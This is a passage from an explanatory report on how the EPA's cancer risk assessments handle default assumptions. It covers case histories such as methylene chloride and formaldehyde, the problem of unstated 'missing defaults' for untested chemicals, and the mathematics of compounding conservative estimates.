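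Most of the evidence fits both explanations. Rats without the protein would escape tumours whether it kills cells by accumulating or by delivering a poison, so the experiment with the strain that lacks it does not decide between them. Female rats and mice presumably have other carrier proteins and do not develop the tumours, which counts against Melnick's argument but doesn't show that every human carrier protein is harmless. The EPA's policy therefore rests on a mode of action that is well supported but not the only one possible. Finkel's standard, that the default must become implausible, would have been harder to meet here than the agency's standard of consensus.

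### Methylene chloride and the dose that reaches the tissue

Methylene chloride is a solvent that causes tumours in mice and rats but not in hamsters, and studies of exposed people have been inconclusive. Using animal data scaled by body surface area, the EPA originally estimated that breathing air containing 1 microgram of the solvent per cubic metre added a lifetime cancer risk of 4.1 in a million. The agency later cut this to 0.47 in a million because it revised its estimate of how much of the harmful substance reaches human tissue. It still regarded the animal tumours as relevant to people.

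The body disposes of methylene chloride by two routes, and the research suggested that a product of the second causes the tumours. If *C* is the concentration in the tissue, the amounts the two routes process in a given time are roughly:

First route: *V* × *C* / (*K* + *C*)

Second route: *k* × *C*

*V* is the first route's maximum rate, *K* is the concentration at which it works at half that rate, and *k* is a constant. At low concentrations, both routes speed up in proportion to *C*. At high concentrations, the first route is close to its limit, so the second takes nearly all the excess.

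With the invented values *V* = 100, *K* = 10 and *k* = 1, 0.99 units go through the first route and 0.1 through the second at a concentration of 0.1, so the second route's share is 9%. At a concentration of 1,000, 99 units go through the first route and 1,000 through the second, whose share rises to 91%. The animal tests used up to 4,000 parts per million in air, where the second route matters most. With these numbers, scaling down from those tests by the amount inhaled would overstate the harmful product at low doses about tenfold. The second route is also less active in human tissue than in mouse tissue.

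The EPA replaced only part of its default. It kept the surface-area factor but now described it as an allowance for people being more sensitive than animals to the same internal dose. Peer reviewers and the Science Advisory Board supported the change.

The model needs values for quantities such as enzyme rates, which researchers know only approximately. Neither the EPA nor the model's developers had considered how much errors in these values might affect the result. Portier and Kaplan (1989) did, and their analysis suggested that an agency wanting to remain cautious should have raised its original estimate instead of lowering it. A cautious estimate is an upper limit, so if the true risk might be ten times the modelled 0.47 in a million, the estimate should be 4.7 in a million, which is higher than the 4.1 that the model replaced. The comparison may be unfair to the model, because the simpler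 method had similar uncertainties that nobody had counted, but a better description of the body doesn't automatically justify a lower limit.

In 2011 the EPA lowered the figure again, to about 0.01 in a million, using a version of the model that allowed for people's genetic differences in the second route. It kept the linear default because it had concluded that methylene chloride causes tumours through mutation. Knowledge of the mechanism had reduced the estimate by a factor of about 400 and strengthened the case for the default.

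### "Plausible but unproven"

Trichloroethylene, used to degrease metal, caused liver tumours in a strain of mice particularly prone to them. The mice turn the chemical into trichloroacetic acid, which causes liver tumours by itself and also makes peroxisomes, small structures inside liver cells, multiply. Some scientists proposed that the multiplying peroxisomes caused the tumours. Human liver cells might respond much less, and small doses might have disproportionately little effect.

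The Science Advisory Board held a workshop on the idea in 1987. The board accepted the argument about male-rat kidneys but declined to endorse this one, calling a causal link "plausible but unproven". It still considered the research the most promising available for immediate use in risk assessment, and it criticised the EPA for not seriously evaluating recent studies and for presenting the uncertainties poorly. The default stayed in place, but officials could reasonably have expected to be told about the alternative.

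The EPA finished its reassessment in 2011 and again found too little evidence that peroxisomes explained the mouse liver tumours. It classified trichloroethylene as carcinogenic to humans, chiefly because of kidney cancer in exposed workers, and extrapolated the risk to low doses in a straight line because it judged that the kidney tumours arise through mutation. Its new risk estimate, about 4 in a million at 1 microgram per cubic metre, was roughly double the one from the 1980s. If the board had accepted the peroxisome argument in 1987 and the EPA had then relaxed its controls, the EPA would have based that decision on liver tumours, which turned out to be less important than kidney cancer.

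In 1988 the EPA asked the board to approve a new estimate for dioxin because research suggested that the chemical acts by binding to a particular receptor in cells. The board agreed that the linear model had weaknesses and that models based on the receptor were promising, but it found no scientific basis for changing the number. A later conference confirmed that scientists agreed about the receptor, but they did not agree that it ruled out a straight line at low doses. Knowing the first step of a mechanism doesn't establish how risk changes with dose if the later steps are unknown.

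### Formaldehyde, from 37 tumours to two

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in glues, wood panels and plastics, and living things produce it too. A straight line from the rat results at 14.3 parts per million (ppm) predicted 37 nasal tumours at 5.6 ppm and 15 at 2 ppm. The laboratory found two at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm.

A straight line from the top dose therefore fits the rat data poorly, but that does not show what happens below 2 ppm. Even if none of 200 rats develops a tumour, the true risk could be as high as 1.5%, far above the risks regulators want to rule out.

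Researchers looked for a better measure of dose than the concentration of formaldehyde in the air. Formaldehyde binds proteins to DNA, and they counted these cross-links in the nasal tissue of rats. Like the tumours, the cross-links rose steeply with concentration, so a given amount of formaldehyde produced fewer cross-links at low concentrations than at high ones. Monkeys, which breathe more like people than rats do, had fewer cross-links than rats at the same concentration.

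| Measure of dose | Estimated extra lifetime risk at 1 ppm |
|---|---|
| Concentration in air (EPA, 1987) | 1.6 in 100 |
| Cross-links in rats (EPA, 1991) | 2.8 in 1,000 |
| Cross-links in monkeys (EPA, 1991) | 3.3 in 10,000 |

The estimate fell nearly sixfold when the EPA switched to cross-links measured in rats, and by a further factor of eight or nine when it used the monkey measurements. The agency used the cross-links only to indicate how much formaldehyde reached the tissue, and thought scientists knew too little to say whether the cross-links helped cause the tumours.

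The Science Advisory Board reviewed this work in 1992 and asked for another estimate, based on human studies, and a report presenting all the estimates with their uncertainties. At the time, 28 human studies provided only limited evidence, partly because smoking and wood dust also cause cancers of the nose and throat. The EPA never adopted the lower figures in its IRIS database, which kept the 1987 estimate for more than three decades.

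### The 2024 assessment and the 2025 proposal

IRIS scientists completed a new assessment in August 2024. It was 926 pages long and took 35 years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA’s Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk*. They concluded that inhaled formaldehyde causes cancer in people. They based their risk estimate on cancers of the upper throat among factory workers, so they no longer needed to convert results from rats or monkeys. They kept the straight-line assumption, partly because formaldehyde can cause mutations. They estimated a cancer risk of 1.1 in 100,000 from lifetime exposure to 1 microgram per cubic metre. One ppm is 1,230 micrograms per cubic metre, so a straight line gives a risk of about 1.4 in 100 at 1 ppm, almost the same as in 1987.

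The EPA's chemicals office used the IRIS values in the risk evaluation it completed in December 2024 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A year later, under a new administration, the same office proposed to drop them. The EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) suggests using a threshold of 0.3 ppm, based on irritation of the eyes and nose, to protect people from every effect of inhaling formaldehyde, including cancer. The office would not estimate cancer risk separately.

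The proposal depends on a mode of action in which formaldehyde damages cells in the nose, and tumours develop because the tissue keeps repairing itself. In long-term rat studies, the cells did not multiply abnormally at about 1 ppm or below. People notice irritation at lower concentrations. The argument is that if regulators prevent irritation, they also prevent the cell damage and therefore the cancer. The office accepts that people who breathe more than 0.3 ppm for long periods could develop cancer.

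Its reviewers gave it considerable support. In 2024 the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals advised against using the IRIS cancer estimate and reported that most of the information presented to it favoured a threshold. Many members thought that the mode of action without genetic damage "predominates". The Human Studies Review Board, which examined experiments on volunteers, suggested that irritation could serve as a lower bound for harmful effects. The WHO had also taken a threshold approach in its 2010 guideline for indoor air. But a National Academies panel reviewed the draft IRIS assessment in 2023 and found its conclusions supported by the evidence. The chemicals office discounts that review because the panel did not assess the hazard itself, and notes that the panel could not fully reproduce the EPA's evaluation of one study.

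The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, welcomed the threshold and argued that the earlier evaluation could lead to needlessly strict rules. The California Attorney General and other states objected that concentrations too low to irritate anyone could still cause harm over time. PRHE, a health research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, published comments calling the proposal a "profound departure" from the 2024 findings.

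The states object that formaldehyde might also act by the rival mode, causing a few mutations at concentrations that damage no cells, even if cell damage causes nearly all the tumours at 6 or 14 ppm. The committee answers that preventing irritation would protect against any other mode too, but the evidence for a threshold comes mainly from the cell-damage mode. For someone who breathes 0.02 ppm for life, far too little to cause irritation, the 2024 straight line gives an extra risk of nearly 3 in 10,000. Under the proposal, that concentration is well below the threshold and raises no concern. No study of rats or people is large enough to show directly which is right.

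### Where the 0.3 comes from

The threshold itself leaves little margin. In 2024 the chemicals office started from 0.5 ppm and divided by an uncertainty factor of three for differences between people, which gives 0.17 ppm. In 2025 it lowered the starting point to 0.3 ppm, which looks stricter, but reduced the factor to one, so the limit rose to 0.3 ppm. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* accordingly reported that the proposal nearly doubles the allowable exposure.

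The office reasoned that irritation happens where the gas touches the body, so differences in how people process chemicals hardly matter, and that children and people with asthma do not seem to be more easily irritated. Both panels had recommended a smaller factor than the usual ten. The Human Studies Review Board thought no factor was needed, and the other committee suggested one or three.

The experiments are less reassuring than the office's summary. It reports that volunteers showed no effects at steady concentrations of 0.5 ppm or below, but its own table of the studies includes a 1983 experiment in which volunteers reported discomfort at 0.24 and 0.4 ppm after the first two hours. In another experiment, hypersensitive people reported more irritation at 0.3 ppm with brief peaks of 0.6 ppm. Discomfort is less serious than cancer, and the office treats irritation as a warning that comes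 well before serious harm. But with a factor of one, a person slightly more sensitive than these volunteers would have no protection from irritation, the effect the threshold is supposed to prevent.

The immediate consequences would be limited. The EPA still finds that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk, and only five of the uses it examined would no longer show an inhalation risk to workers. The larger change is in the agency's method. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review called it a "sea-change" from effectively defaulting to IRIS values.

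Public comments closed on 2 February 2026. In September, the EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* page still listed the revision as a draft and said further peer review was unnecessary because the office was following its reviewers' recommendations. The revision does follow the chemicals committee's advice fairly closely, but neither panel had reviewed the final combination of 0.3 ppm and a factor of one.

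Salon's *A huge setback* (2026) reported in May that the EPA's deputy administrator had told the agency's offices to review their use of IRIS assessments and advised against relying on them in future rules. The offices that write regulations are to assess toxicity themselves. The EPA's press office said that this would not put people at risk and that any change to a standard would still need public participation. Formaldehyde is an early indication of how this could work, since the office that regulates it also chose the new threshold.

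### Why some departures succeeded

| Case | Default at issue | What happened | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-rat kidney tumours | Animal tumours indicate a human hazard | EPA accepted the departure in 1991 | These tumours no longer count |
| Methylene chloride | Conversion of animal doses by surface area | EPA replaced part of the default | Fell from 4.1 to 0.47 in a million |
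| Trichloroethylene | Mouse liver tumours count, with a straight line | Reviewers declined in 1987, and EPA declined in 2011 | None from the proposed mechanism |
| Dioxin | Straight line | Reviewers found no basis for a change | None |
| Formaldehyde, 1991 | Concentration in air as the measure of dose | EPA drafted new estimates but never put them in IRIS | Would have fallen about fiftyfold |
| Formaldehyde, 2025 | Straight line | EPA proposed a threshold and had not decided by September 2026 | Would remove the cancer estimate |

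The two accepted departures rest on things laboratories can observe. A pathologist can look for droplets in a kidney, and a chemist can measure how fast human tissue processes methylene chloride. Supporters of a threshold for dioxin or formaldehyde have to show what happens at doses where tumours, if there are any, are too rare to count, so they can argue only indirectly, by tracing the steps that precede a tumour.

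The successful proposals were also narrow. Assessors apply the kidney criteria to one kind of tumour, chemical by chemical, and keep every other default. If Melnick is right, the mistake will affect only the assessment of those tumours and the kidney disease that comes with them, whereas a mistaken threshold for formaldehyde would affect everyone who breathes it at low concentrations.

Agreement among reviewers mattered in all the older cases, when the EPA relied mostly on one advisory board. For formaldehyde, several panels with different instructions have examined the evidence and reached different views. This shows a weakness in using reviewer agreement as a test for leaving a default, since an agency that can choose which panel to follow can find support for either keeping the default or leaving it.

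In every departure from a default that the 1994 committee examined, the EPA lowered its risk estimate. This is partly because defaults are set deliberately high, so better information should usually lower the estimate. It also fits Finkel's suspicion that researchers look harder for reasons to lower estimates than to raise them. The committee stressed that new data could also raise an estimate, and Portier and Kaplan's analysis suggests that this might have happened with methylene chloride.

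Since 2005 the EPA has used knowledge of mechanism to raise some risk estimates. If a chemical causes cancer through mutation, and there are no data on how it affects the young, assessors assume that children are more susceptible. They multiply the risk by ten for exposure before the age of two and by three from two to sixteen. Over a 70-year life with constant exposure, the average multiplier is (2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1) / 70, or about 1.7. The IRIS scientists applied this adjustment to formaldehyde in 2024, which raised their estimate of cancer risk at 1 ppm from about 0.8 in 100 to 1.4 in 100. The adjustment is itself a default, and data on how a particular chemical affects children can replace it.

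## What happens when no default has been declared?

The age adjustment of 2005 filled a gap in the EPA's 1986 guidelines. The agency had given no figure for how much more sensitive children might be than adults, so assessors made no adjustment. This had the same effect as multiplying by one, which assumes that children and adults are equally sensitive. In 1994 the National Research Council used the term **missing defaults** for gaps like this, where an agency has declared no assumption and an unstated one operates instead. The same can happen in any risk assessment, including one of an AI model whose abilities the developer has only partly tested.

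Analysts in other fields also rely on undeclared defaults. If nobody has studied whether two quantities are related, an analyst will often treat them as independent. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* points out that this sets their correlation at exactly zero, when it could be anything from −1 to 1. Zero may be a sensible choice, but the analyst has not had to defend it, and a critic has trouble producing evidence against an assumption that the guidelines don't state.

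### Blank entries count as zero

In 1990 Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants. Four years later, according to the National Academies, only 51 of them had a unit risk estimate, which is the extra lifetime cancer risk from a standard amount of exposure. Thirteen of those estimates were for swallowing the chemical, which makes them less useful for air pollution. The other 38, covering a fifth of the list, were for breathing it.

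To find the total cancer risk from a factory's emissions, an assessor multiplies the concentration of each chemical by its unit risk and adds up the results. A chemical without a unit risk adds nothing, however much of it the factory emits. Some of the other 138 pollutants may not cause cancer, and for them zero is correct. But the total is the same whether good tests found no sign that a chemical causes cancer or nobody has tested it.

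In 2009 the National Research Council found that the EPA's air, drinking-water and hazardous-waste programmes still worked this way, with few exceptions. If there was too little evidence to judge whether a chemical causes cancer, assessors recorded the lack of evidence and calculated no potency. The vast majority of chemicals in production lacked a cancer potency, a reference dose or both. The council noted that a fairly short list of well-studied chemicals therefore tends to determine the result of a risk assessment at a contaminated waste site.

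The EPA sets no reference dose for a chemical if its uncertainty factors multiply to more than 3,000. Suppose two chemicals both harm animals at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The better-studied one needs a factor of 3,000, so its reference dose is 0.0033 mg per kilogram a day. The other has one more gap in its data and would need a factor of 10,000, so it has no reference dose. The EPA has good reason to distrust a number so uncertain, but its rule may leave the chemical it knows less about without a limit.

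Factories still control untested pollutants to some extent. The law required them to install pollution controls before anyone estimated the remaining risk, and equipment that captures one pollutant usually captures others. The unstated assumption that untested pollutants pose zero risk matters more when officials later decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or when a company replaces a regulated chemical with an untested one.

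### Differences between people

The EPA's cancer guidelines also gave no value for how much people differ in susceptibility, which amounted to assuming that everyone is equally susceptible (a factor of one). The National Research Council considered this scientifically implausible. Preliminary studies suggested that about one person in ten is 25 to 50 times more or less susceptible than the median person. For effects other than cancer, the EPA already allowed a factor of up to ten.

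Such large differences can change the estimate for a whole population as well as for sensitive individuals. The studies fitted a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which a few people are far more sensitive than most, with a standard deviation of about 2 on a logarithmic scale. The mean of such a distribution is e^(2²/2), or about 7.4 times the median. If the median person in a city of ten million has a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, calculating from the mean risk gives 74 extra cancers, compared with ten from the median.

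It is unclear whether the EPA's estimates describe the median or the mean. The committee suggested assuming the median, because sensitive animals have little effect on the average at high doses. If a dose gives a typical animal a 10% risk, an animal 25 times as sensitive can have a risk of at most 100%, not 250%. But if people are generally less sensitive than the test animals, the EPA's estimates are already too high, which offsets the underestimate from using the median instead of the mean.

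Some committee members thought a factor of ten was a reasonable starting point for protecting sensitive people, but others did not think the evidence justified it. The committee agreed that the EPA should declare some value, and accepted a factor of one if the agency interpreted the law as protecting a highly exposed person of average susceptibility. Declaring a factor of one would not change the calculation, but it would let the public see the choice and challenge it.

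### Suspect families and mixtures

When some members of a chemical family cause cancer, an assessor needs an assumption about the rest. The EPA's 1986 guidelines did not contain one, and the agency treated three families in three different ways.

The EPA used a single risk estimate, based on studies of people, for every cadmium compound. The best animal test would have given an estimate 50 times higher. The agency and its Science Advisory Board agreed that the compounds might differ in how easily they dissolve and enter the body, which could explain the discrepancy. But the agency had no method for allowing for this, so in effect it assumed that all cadmium compounds were equally potent.

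For nickel, the EPA listed only refinery dust, nickel subsulfide and nickel carbonyl as carcinogens. The advisory board agreed with this list, and the evidence on other nickel compounds was thin. But the EPA acknowledged that the nickel ion itself might be what causes cancer, in which case all nickel compounds could be carcinogenic to some degree. The other compounds had no potency estimate and added nothing to the total, so an untested nickel compound counted as harmless, even though untested cadmium compounds were treated as carcinogens.

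The EPA had a formal method for estimating differences in potency within a chemical family only for dioxins. It gave each related compound a potency relative to the best-studied dioxin. Ten units of a compound with a relative potency of 0.1 count as one unit of that dioxin.

Chemical mixtures raise a similar problem. In its 1986 guidelines for mixtures, the EPA told assessors to look for studies of the mixture itself, then of a similar mixture, then of how pairs of its chemicals interact. If they found none of these, they were to add the effects together. Addition is a declared default, but it assumes that the chemicals don't interact. The true risk could be higher than the sum if one chemical blocks the enzyme that clears another from the body, or lower if it blocks an enzyme that makes the other harmful.

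For effects with thresholds, the National Academies described this "crude additivity" as relatively uncontroversial in regulation. It is certainly better than assessing each chemical alone, because several irritants can have an effect together even when each is below its own limit. In the National Academies appendix on plausible conservatism, Finkel expected that factors scientists had overlooked, such as chemicals strengthening each other's effects, would more often raise the true risk than lower it. He based this on logic, not a count of cases, and accepted that some surprises could lower the risk.

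*Science and Decisions* lists several other missing defaults in the EPA's cancer assessments:

| Gap | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|
| Exposure before birth | It causes no cancer |
| Age, for carcinogens not shown to cause mutations | Children are as susceptible as adults |
| Standard rodent tests start dosing in adulthood and miss late old age | They represent a lifetime of exposure |
| Other exposures and existing illness, for chemicals with a nonlinear dose-response curve | They do not affect the chemical's risk |

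### Replacing zero with an estimate

The National Research Council asked the EPA to search its assessments for missing defaults, examine the basis for each, and replace any it could not justify with explicit defaults. For untested chemicals, it proposed starting with the range of potencies found among tested chemicals, including the share with no effect. Assessors would narrow the range as they learned more. They could begin with the chemical's structure, add the results of short-term tests, and finally compare the chemical with closely related ones that toxicologists had studied thoroughly.

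An example shows how much this could matter. Factory A emits one well-tested solvent, which adds 4 in a million to its neighbours' cancer risk. Factory B emits a tested solvent that adds 1 in a million, plus three untested chemicals. Suppose that 70% of tested chemicals with similar structures do not cause cancer, and that the other 30% would each add an average of 5 in a million at these concentrations. Across all the similar tested chemicals, the average added risk is then 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 in a million per chemical.

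| Assumed risk from each untested chemical (per million) | Factory A (per million) | Factory B (per million) | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 1 | A |
| 1.5, the average for similar chemicals | 4 | 5.5 | B |
| 3, a cautious value | 4 | 10 | B |

Officials would deal with Factory A first if they used the unstated zero, but with Factory B first if they used the average. The average doesn't describe any single chemical, but it is good enough for ranking many. Under the unstated zero, Factory A could also reduce its estimated risk to zero by switching to an untested solvent, even though nobody would know whether its neighbours were any safer.

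Assuming zero also discourages testing. If Factory B's owner pays to test one of the three chemicals, the result cannot lower the factory's estimated risk and has a 30% chance of raising it. If officials assume the average instead, the estimate has a 70% chance of falling by 1.5 and a 30% chance of rising by about 3.5. These cancel out, so the owner no longer expects a penalty for testing but still has to pay for it. At the cautious value of 3, testing lowers the estimate by 1.5 on average. A default therefore has to be somewhat pessimistic to reward testing, which supports Finkel's argument for starting with high estimates. Companies have other reasons to test, such as legal duties and fear of lawsuits, so the strength of this incentive probably varies a good deal.

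The right starting value is hard to find. The Council warned that laboratories may have chosen chemicals for long-term tests because they already looked dangerous, in which case the range would overstate the risk from untested chemicals. But if companies test the chemicals they expect to pass, the ones they leave untested could be more dangerous than average. The Council thought a database might already be feasible for cancer and a few other effects, but not for many of the most worrying ones, such as harm to the developing brain. It expected the full system to take 10 to 20 years.

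### Partial repairs

The early-life factors of ten and three are the clearest case of the EPA replacing an unstated factor of one with a declared number. They make the most difference when exposure is brief and early in life. Without them, the estimated risk for someone exposed only during the first two years of life is 2/70, or about 3%, of the risk from lifelong exposure. The factor of ten raises it to 29% of the unadjusted lifetime risk. But for carcinogens that do not act through mutation, assessors still assume that children are as susceptible as adults unless they have evidence of a difference.

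Inference from similar chemicals is more widely useful, and the EPA already relies on it when companies apply to make new chemicals. An untested chemical can therefore receive an estimated toxicity in one EPA office and, in effect, a toxicity of zero in another. The EPA also declares many of its exposure assumptions for new-chemical reviews, such as how much of a chemical remains in equipment before cleaning. According to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025), the agency put these online in November 2025.

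The inference is strongest when related chemicals act in the same way, as dioxins do by binding to one receptor. Even for dioxins, the Science Advisory Board endorsed the relative potencies only as a reasonable interim method and wanted tests of real mixtures. The fiftyfold discrepancy for cadmium suggests how far wrong a single figure for a chemical family could be. Regulators can also use similarity to justify relaxing a limit. The National Research Council quotes a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, who feared in 2004 that the EPA might use a "scrap of evidence" that two chemicals are alike to reduce a safety factor.

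Regulators can sometimes restrict a whole family of chemicals without estimating the toxicity of each one. PFAS are thousands of fluorinated chemicals, few of which toxicologists have studied closely. In 2023, authorities in four European Union countries and Norway proposed restricting nearly all of them, mainly because the chemicals or their breakdown products persist in the environment. Relying on persistence avoids assuming that every PFAS is as toxic as the worst one, but it may restrict some that do little harm. The proposal included temporary exemptions for uses without good substitutes.

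### Would a positive default flag too much?

If officials treated every untested chemical as a hazard, most of the chemicals they flagged could be harmless, as 70% would be in the factory example. They would also be unable to investigate them all. In 1994 the National Academies committee found that there was not enough money or data for full assessments of even the 189 listed air pollutants. It therefore recommended working in stages, starting with cheap, deliberately cautious screening estimates and collecting better data only as far as a decision required.

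The **threshold of toxicological concern** works like the first of these stages. It is an intake so low that even an untested chemical is unlikely to do appreciable harm, judging from the potencies of tested chemicals. In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration adopted a similar idea for substances that pass from packaging into food. The agency can exempt a substance from the usual approval if the substance makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet and there is no reason to suspect that it causes cancer. For someone who eats and drinks 3 kg a day, that limit is 1.5 micrograms a day.

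In a common version for effects other than cancer, toxicologists sort chemicals into three classes by structure. For each class, they find the dose at which 95% of the tested chemicals were harmless to animals, and divide it by 100. About one chemical in twenty has a lower harmless dose, so its safety margin is less than 100-fold. The method also needs a reliable estimate of how much of the chemical people take in.

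Screening in stages protects people only if the first stage is cautious, and the 1994 committee had some doubts about whether the EPA's screening methods were cautious. An assessor who gives untested chemicals a potency of zero will pass every one of them, so a screen needs a default potency above zero to flag any. The National Research Council suggested starting with chemicals whose use could grow because of regulation, such as likely substitutes for a restricted solvent.

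Pesticide regulation offers some evidence that officials can manage a positive default. In 1996 Congress required an extra safety factor of ten to protect infants and children from pesticides, unless the EPA had sufficient evidence for a different value. In 48 of 59 cases later reviewed, the EPA had found the full factor unnecessary. But pesticide makers must submit safety tests before they can sell their products, so the EPA had data to judge by. It would have much less data for most industrial chemicals.

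## Do cautious defaults add up to exaggerated risk?

Missing defaults tend to make a risk look smaller than it is, but critics of the EPA thought its declared defaults made risks look larger, and that the exaggeration grew with every step of the calculation. To estimate the solvent's risk, an assessor multiplies its concentration in the air by the amount people breathe and by its potency. If she picks a high value for all three, each is unlikely to be too low, and their product is much less likely to be. Specialists call this **compounding conservatism**. MassDEP's *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), a paper on cleaning up waste sites in Massachusetts, lists it among the common complaints about risk assessment.

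### The charge

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticised the EPA's caution in *The Dangers of Caution* (1986). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the White House, made similar criticisms in a 1990 report that angered the agencies. Belzer, an OMB economist, then restated them for a wider audience in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), which described a "cascade of biases" that could overstate the expected risk by several powers of ten.

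Belzer's clearest example is drinking water. Assessors assumed that an adult drinks two litres of tap water a day, all from one contaminated source, for seventy years. He says the average adult drinks 1.4 litres of all beverages, less than half of it water, spends more than half their waking hours away from home, and lives at one address for nine years. Each assumption may fit a few people, but hardly anyone fits all three, and together they overstate average exposure more than fiftyfold.

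The length of residence accounts for a factor of 70/9, or nearly eight. But when one family moves out, another usually moves in and drinks the same water. Finkel reports in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that even Maxim, a consultant critical of such assumptions, accepted that assuming a lifetime of residence could give the right total exposure for a community. For an official estimating how many cancers the water will cause, the overstatement is therefore closer to sixfold than fiftyfold.

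Other exaggerations came from assumptions used in place of missing data. Assessors who did not know how much pesticide was on a crop commonly assumed that farmers had treated the whole crop and that it carried the maximum legal residue. In one review, the EPA cut its risk estimate a hundredfold after replacing its exposure assumptions with data.

If every estimate were ten times too high, officials could still deal with the largest risks first. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that some worst-case estimates are more cautious than others, which they called "asymmetric conservatism". One estimate might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 10 chance, and an official who sees only the estimates can't tell which is more cautious. Finkel, who defended most of the EPA's caution, considered this one of the most powerful arguments against it.

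### Multiplying upper limits

Suppose a risk is the product of *n* uncertain quantities whose errors are independent. Each quantity has a lognormal distribution, which is a skewed curve. The **geometric standard deviation**, *g*, measures its spread. The true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between the median divided by *g* and the median multiplied by *g*.

If σ is the natural logarithm of *g*, the 95th percentile of each quantity is *e*^(1.645σ) times its median. An assessor who multiplies *n* of these 95th percentiles gets:

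median risk × *e*^(1.645 × *n* × σ)

This is not the 95th percentile of the risk. The product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal, and their variances add on the logarithmic scale, as QuantEcon's *Fault Tree Uncertainties* explains. The standard deviation therefore grows with the square root of *n*, because errors in different quantities partly cancel. The true 95th percentile is:

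median risk × *e*^(1.645 × √*n* × σ)

The assessor's figure lies 1.645 × √*n* standard deviations above the median, however uncertain the individual quantities are. The ratio of that figure to the true 95th percentile depends on their spread, and equals *e*^(1.645σ(*n* − √*n*)). *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) stated the general result that multiplying independent inputs, each set at the same percentile, gives a risk at a higher percentile.

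| Inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true risk is higher | Chance that every input is too low | Multiple of the true 95th percentile if *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 3 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 37 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million | 150 |

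Some critics used the fourth column instead of the third, reasoning that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the estimate has a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low. Finkel pointed out that this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low. The estimate can also be too low because one input is far too low while the other four are slightly too high. But he exaggerated the critics' mistake by comparing the correct figure for three inputs with their figure for five. For three inputs, the correct figure is 1 in 460, and the critics' method gives 1 in 8,000.

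Compounding also changes the value judgement in the estimate. Finkel explained that choosing the 95th percentile means treating an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, since 95 divided by 5 is 19. An agency that openly chose that ratio for each of three inputs, then multiplied them, would be treating an underestimate as about 450 times as bad without having decided to.

It can also put priorities in the wrong order. Suppose *g* is 3 for every input. Chemical A has a median risk of 10 in a million and one uncertain input, so the assessor reports 61 in a million. Chemical B has a median risk of 0.1 in a million and four uncertain inputs, so she reports 138 in a million. Officials would deal with B first, although A has a higher median, mean and true 95th percentile.

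The uncertainty factors for effects other than cancer raise the same problem. If each factor of ten were the 95th percentile of an adjustment with a median of one, the 95th percentile of four combined would be 10^√4, or 100, not 10,000. But 100 is probably too low, because some of the adjustments are needed in most cases. For example, an assessor who starts from a dose that harmed animals nearly always has to lower it. If each adjustment had a median of about three, the combined 95th percentile would be 1,000. The EPA's use of 3,000 in place of 10,000 is a rough correction for compounding.

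### The average can be high too

Finkel replied that an estimate that is very unlikely to be too low may still not be much higher than the average of the possibilities. Suppose the best estimate is one death a year, with a 60% chance of being right, a 20% chance that the true figure is 0.1 and a 20% chance that it is 10. The average is 0.6 + 0.02 + 2, or 2.62 deaths. Both alternatives differ from the best estimate by a factor of ten, but the higher one adds nine deaths while the lower one removes only 0.9. An official who wants to balance overestimates against underestimates by their size, with no preference for caution, should use the average.

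For a lognormal quantity, the mean is *e*^(σ²/2) times the median. In the National Academies appendix on plausible conservatism, Finkel worked this out for a quantity uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction (*g* = 10). Its mean is 14 times the median, close to the 90th percentile, which is 19 times the median. In his 1989 article he considered a risk that is the product of three such quantities. The exact figures follow from the formulas:

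| Estimate of the risk | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| True 95th percentile | 700 |
| Mean | 2,800 |
| Product of three 90th percentiles | 7,000 |
| Product of three 95th percentiles | 86,000 |

Even the true 95th percentile is only a quarter of the mean here. Multiplying three 90th percentiles overstates the mean by a factor of about 2.5, which Finkel considered barely conservative.

Finkel went further in the appendix, writing that if the 95th percentile of each input is at or below its mean, a longer cascade makes the result less cautious relative to the mean. This is correct, but the condition is demanding. The mean exceeds the 95th percentile only when σ²/2 exceeds 1.645σ, which means that *g* must be more than about 27. Below that, each additional 95th percentile raises the product further above the mean. With three inputs, the product is 30 times the mean if *g* is 10, and 37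 times if *g* is 3.

The mean is also hard to estimate reliably. In the table's example, about 95% of it comes from the top 1% of the distribution, where assessors have the least evidence. The National Research Council warned that small deviations in the extreme tails could matter a great deal. An official who follows Finkel's advice relies on the assumed shape of the distribution at values nobody has observed.

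The same mathematics casts doubt on Belzer's most striking figures. He wrote that the EPA's upper limit might be 5,000 times the expected risk for dioxin, and was about 35,000 times the expected risk for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. But the 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity is at most about 3.9 times its mean, whatever the spread. Compounding alone would need at least seven independent inputs to produce the first ratio and eight to produce the second.

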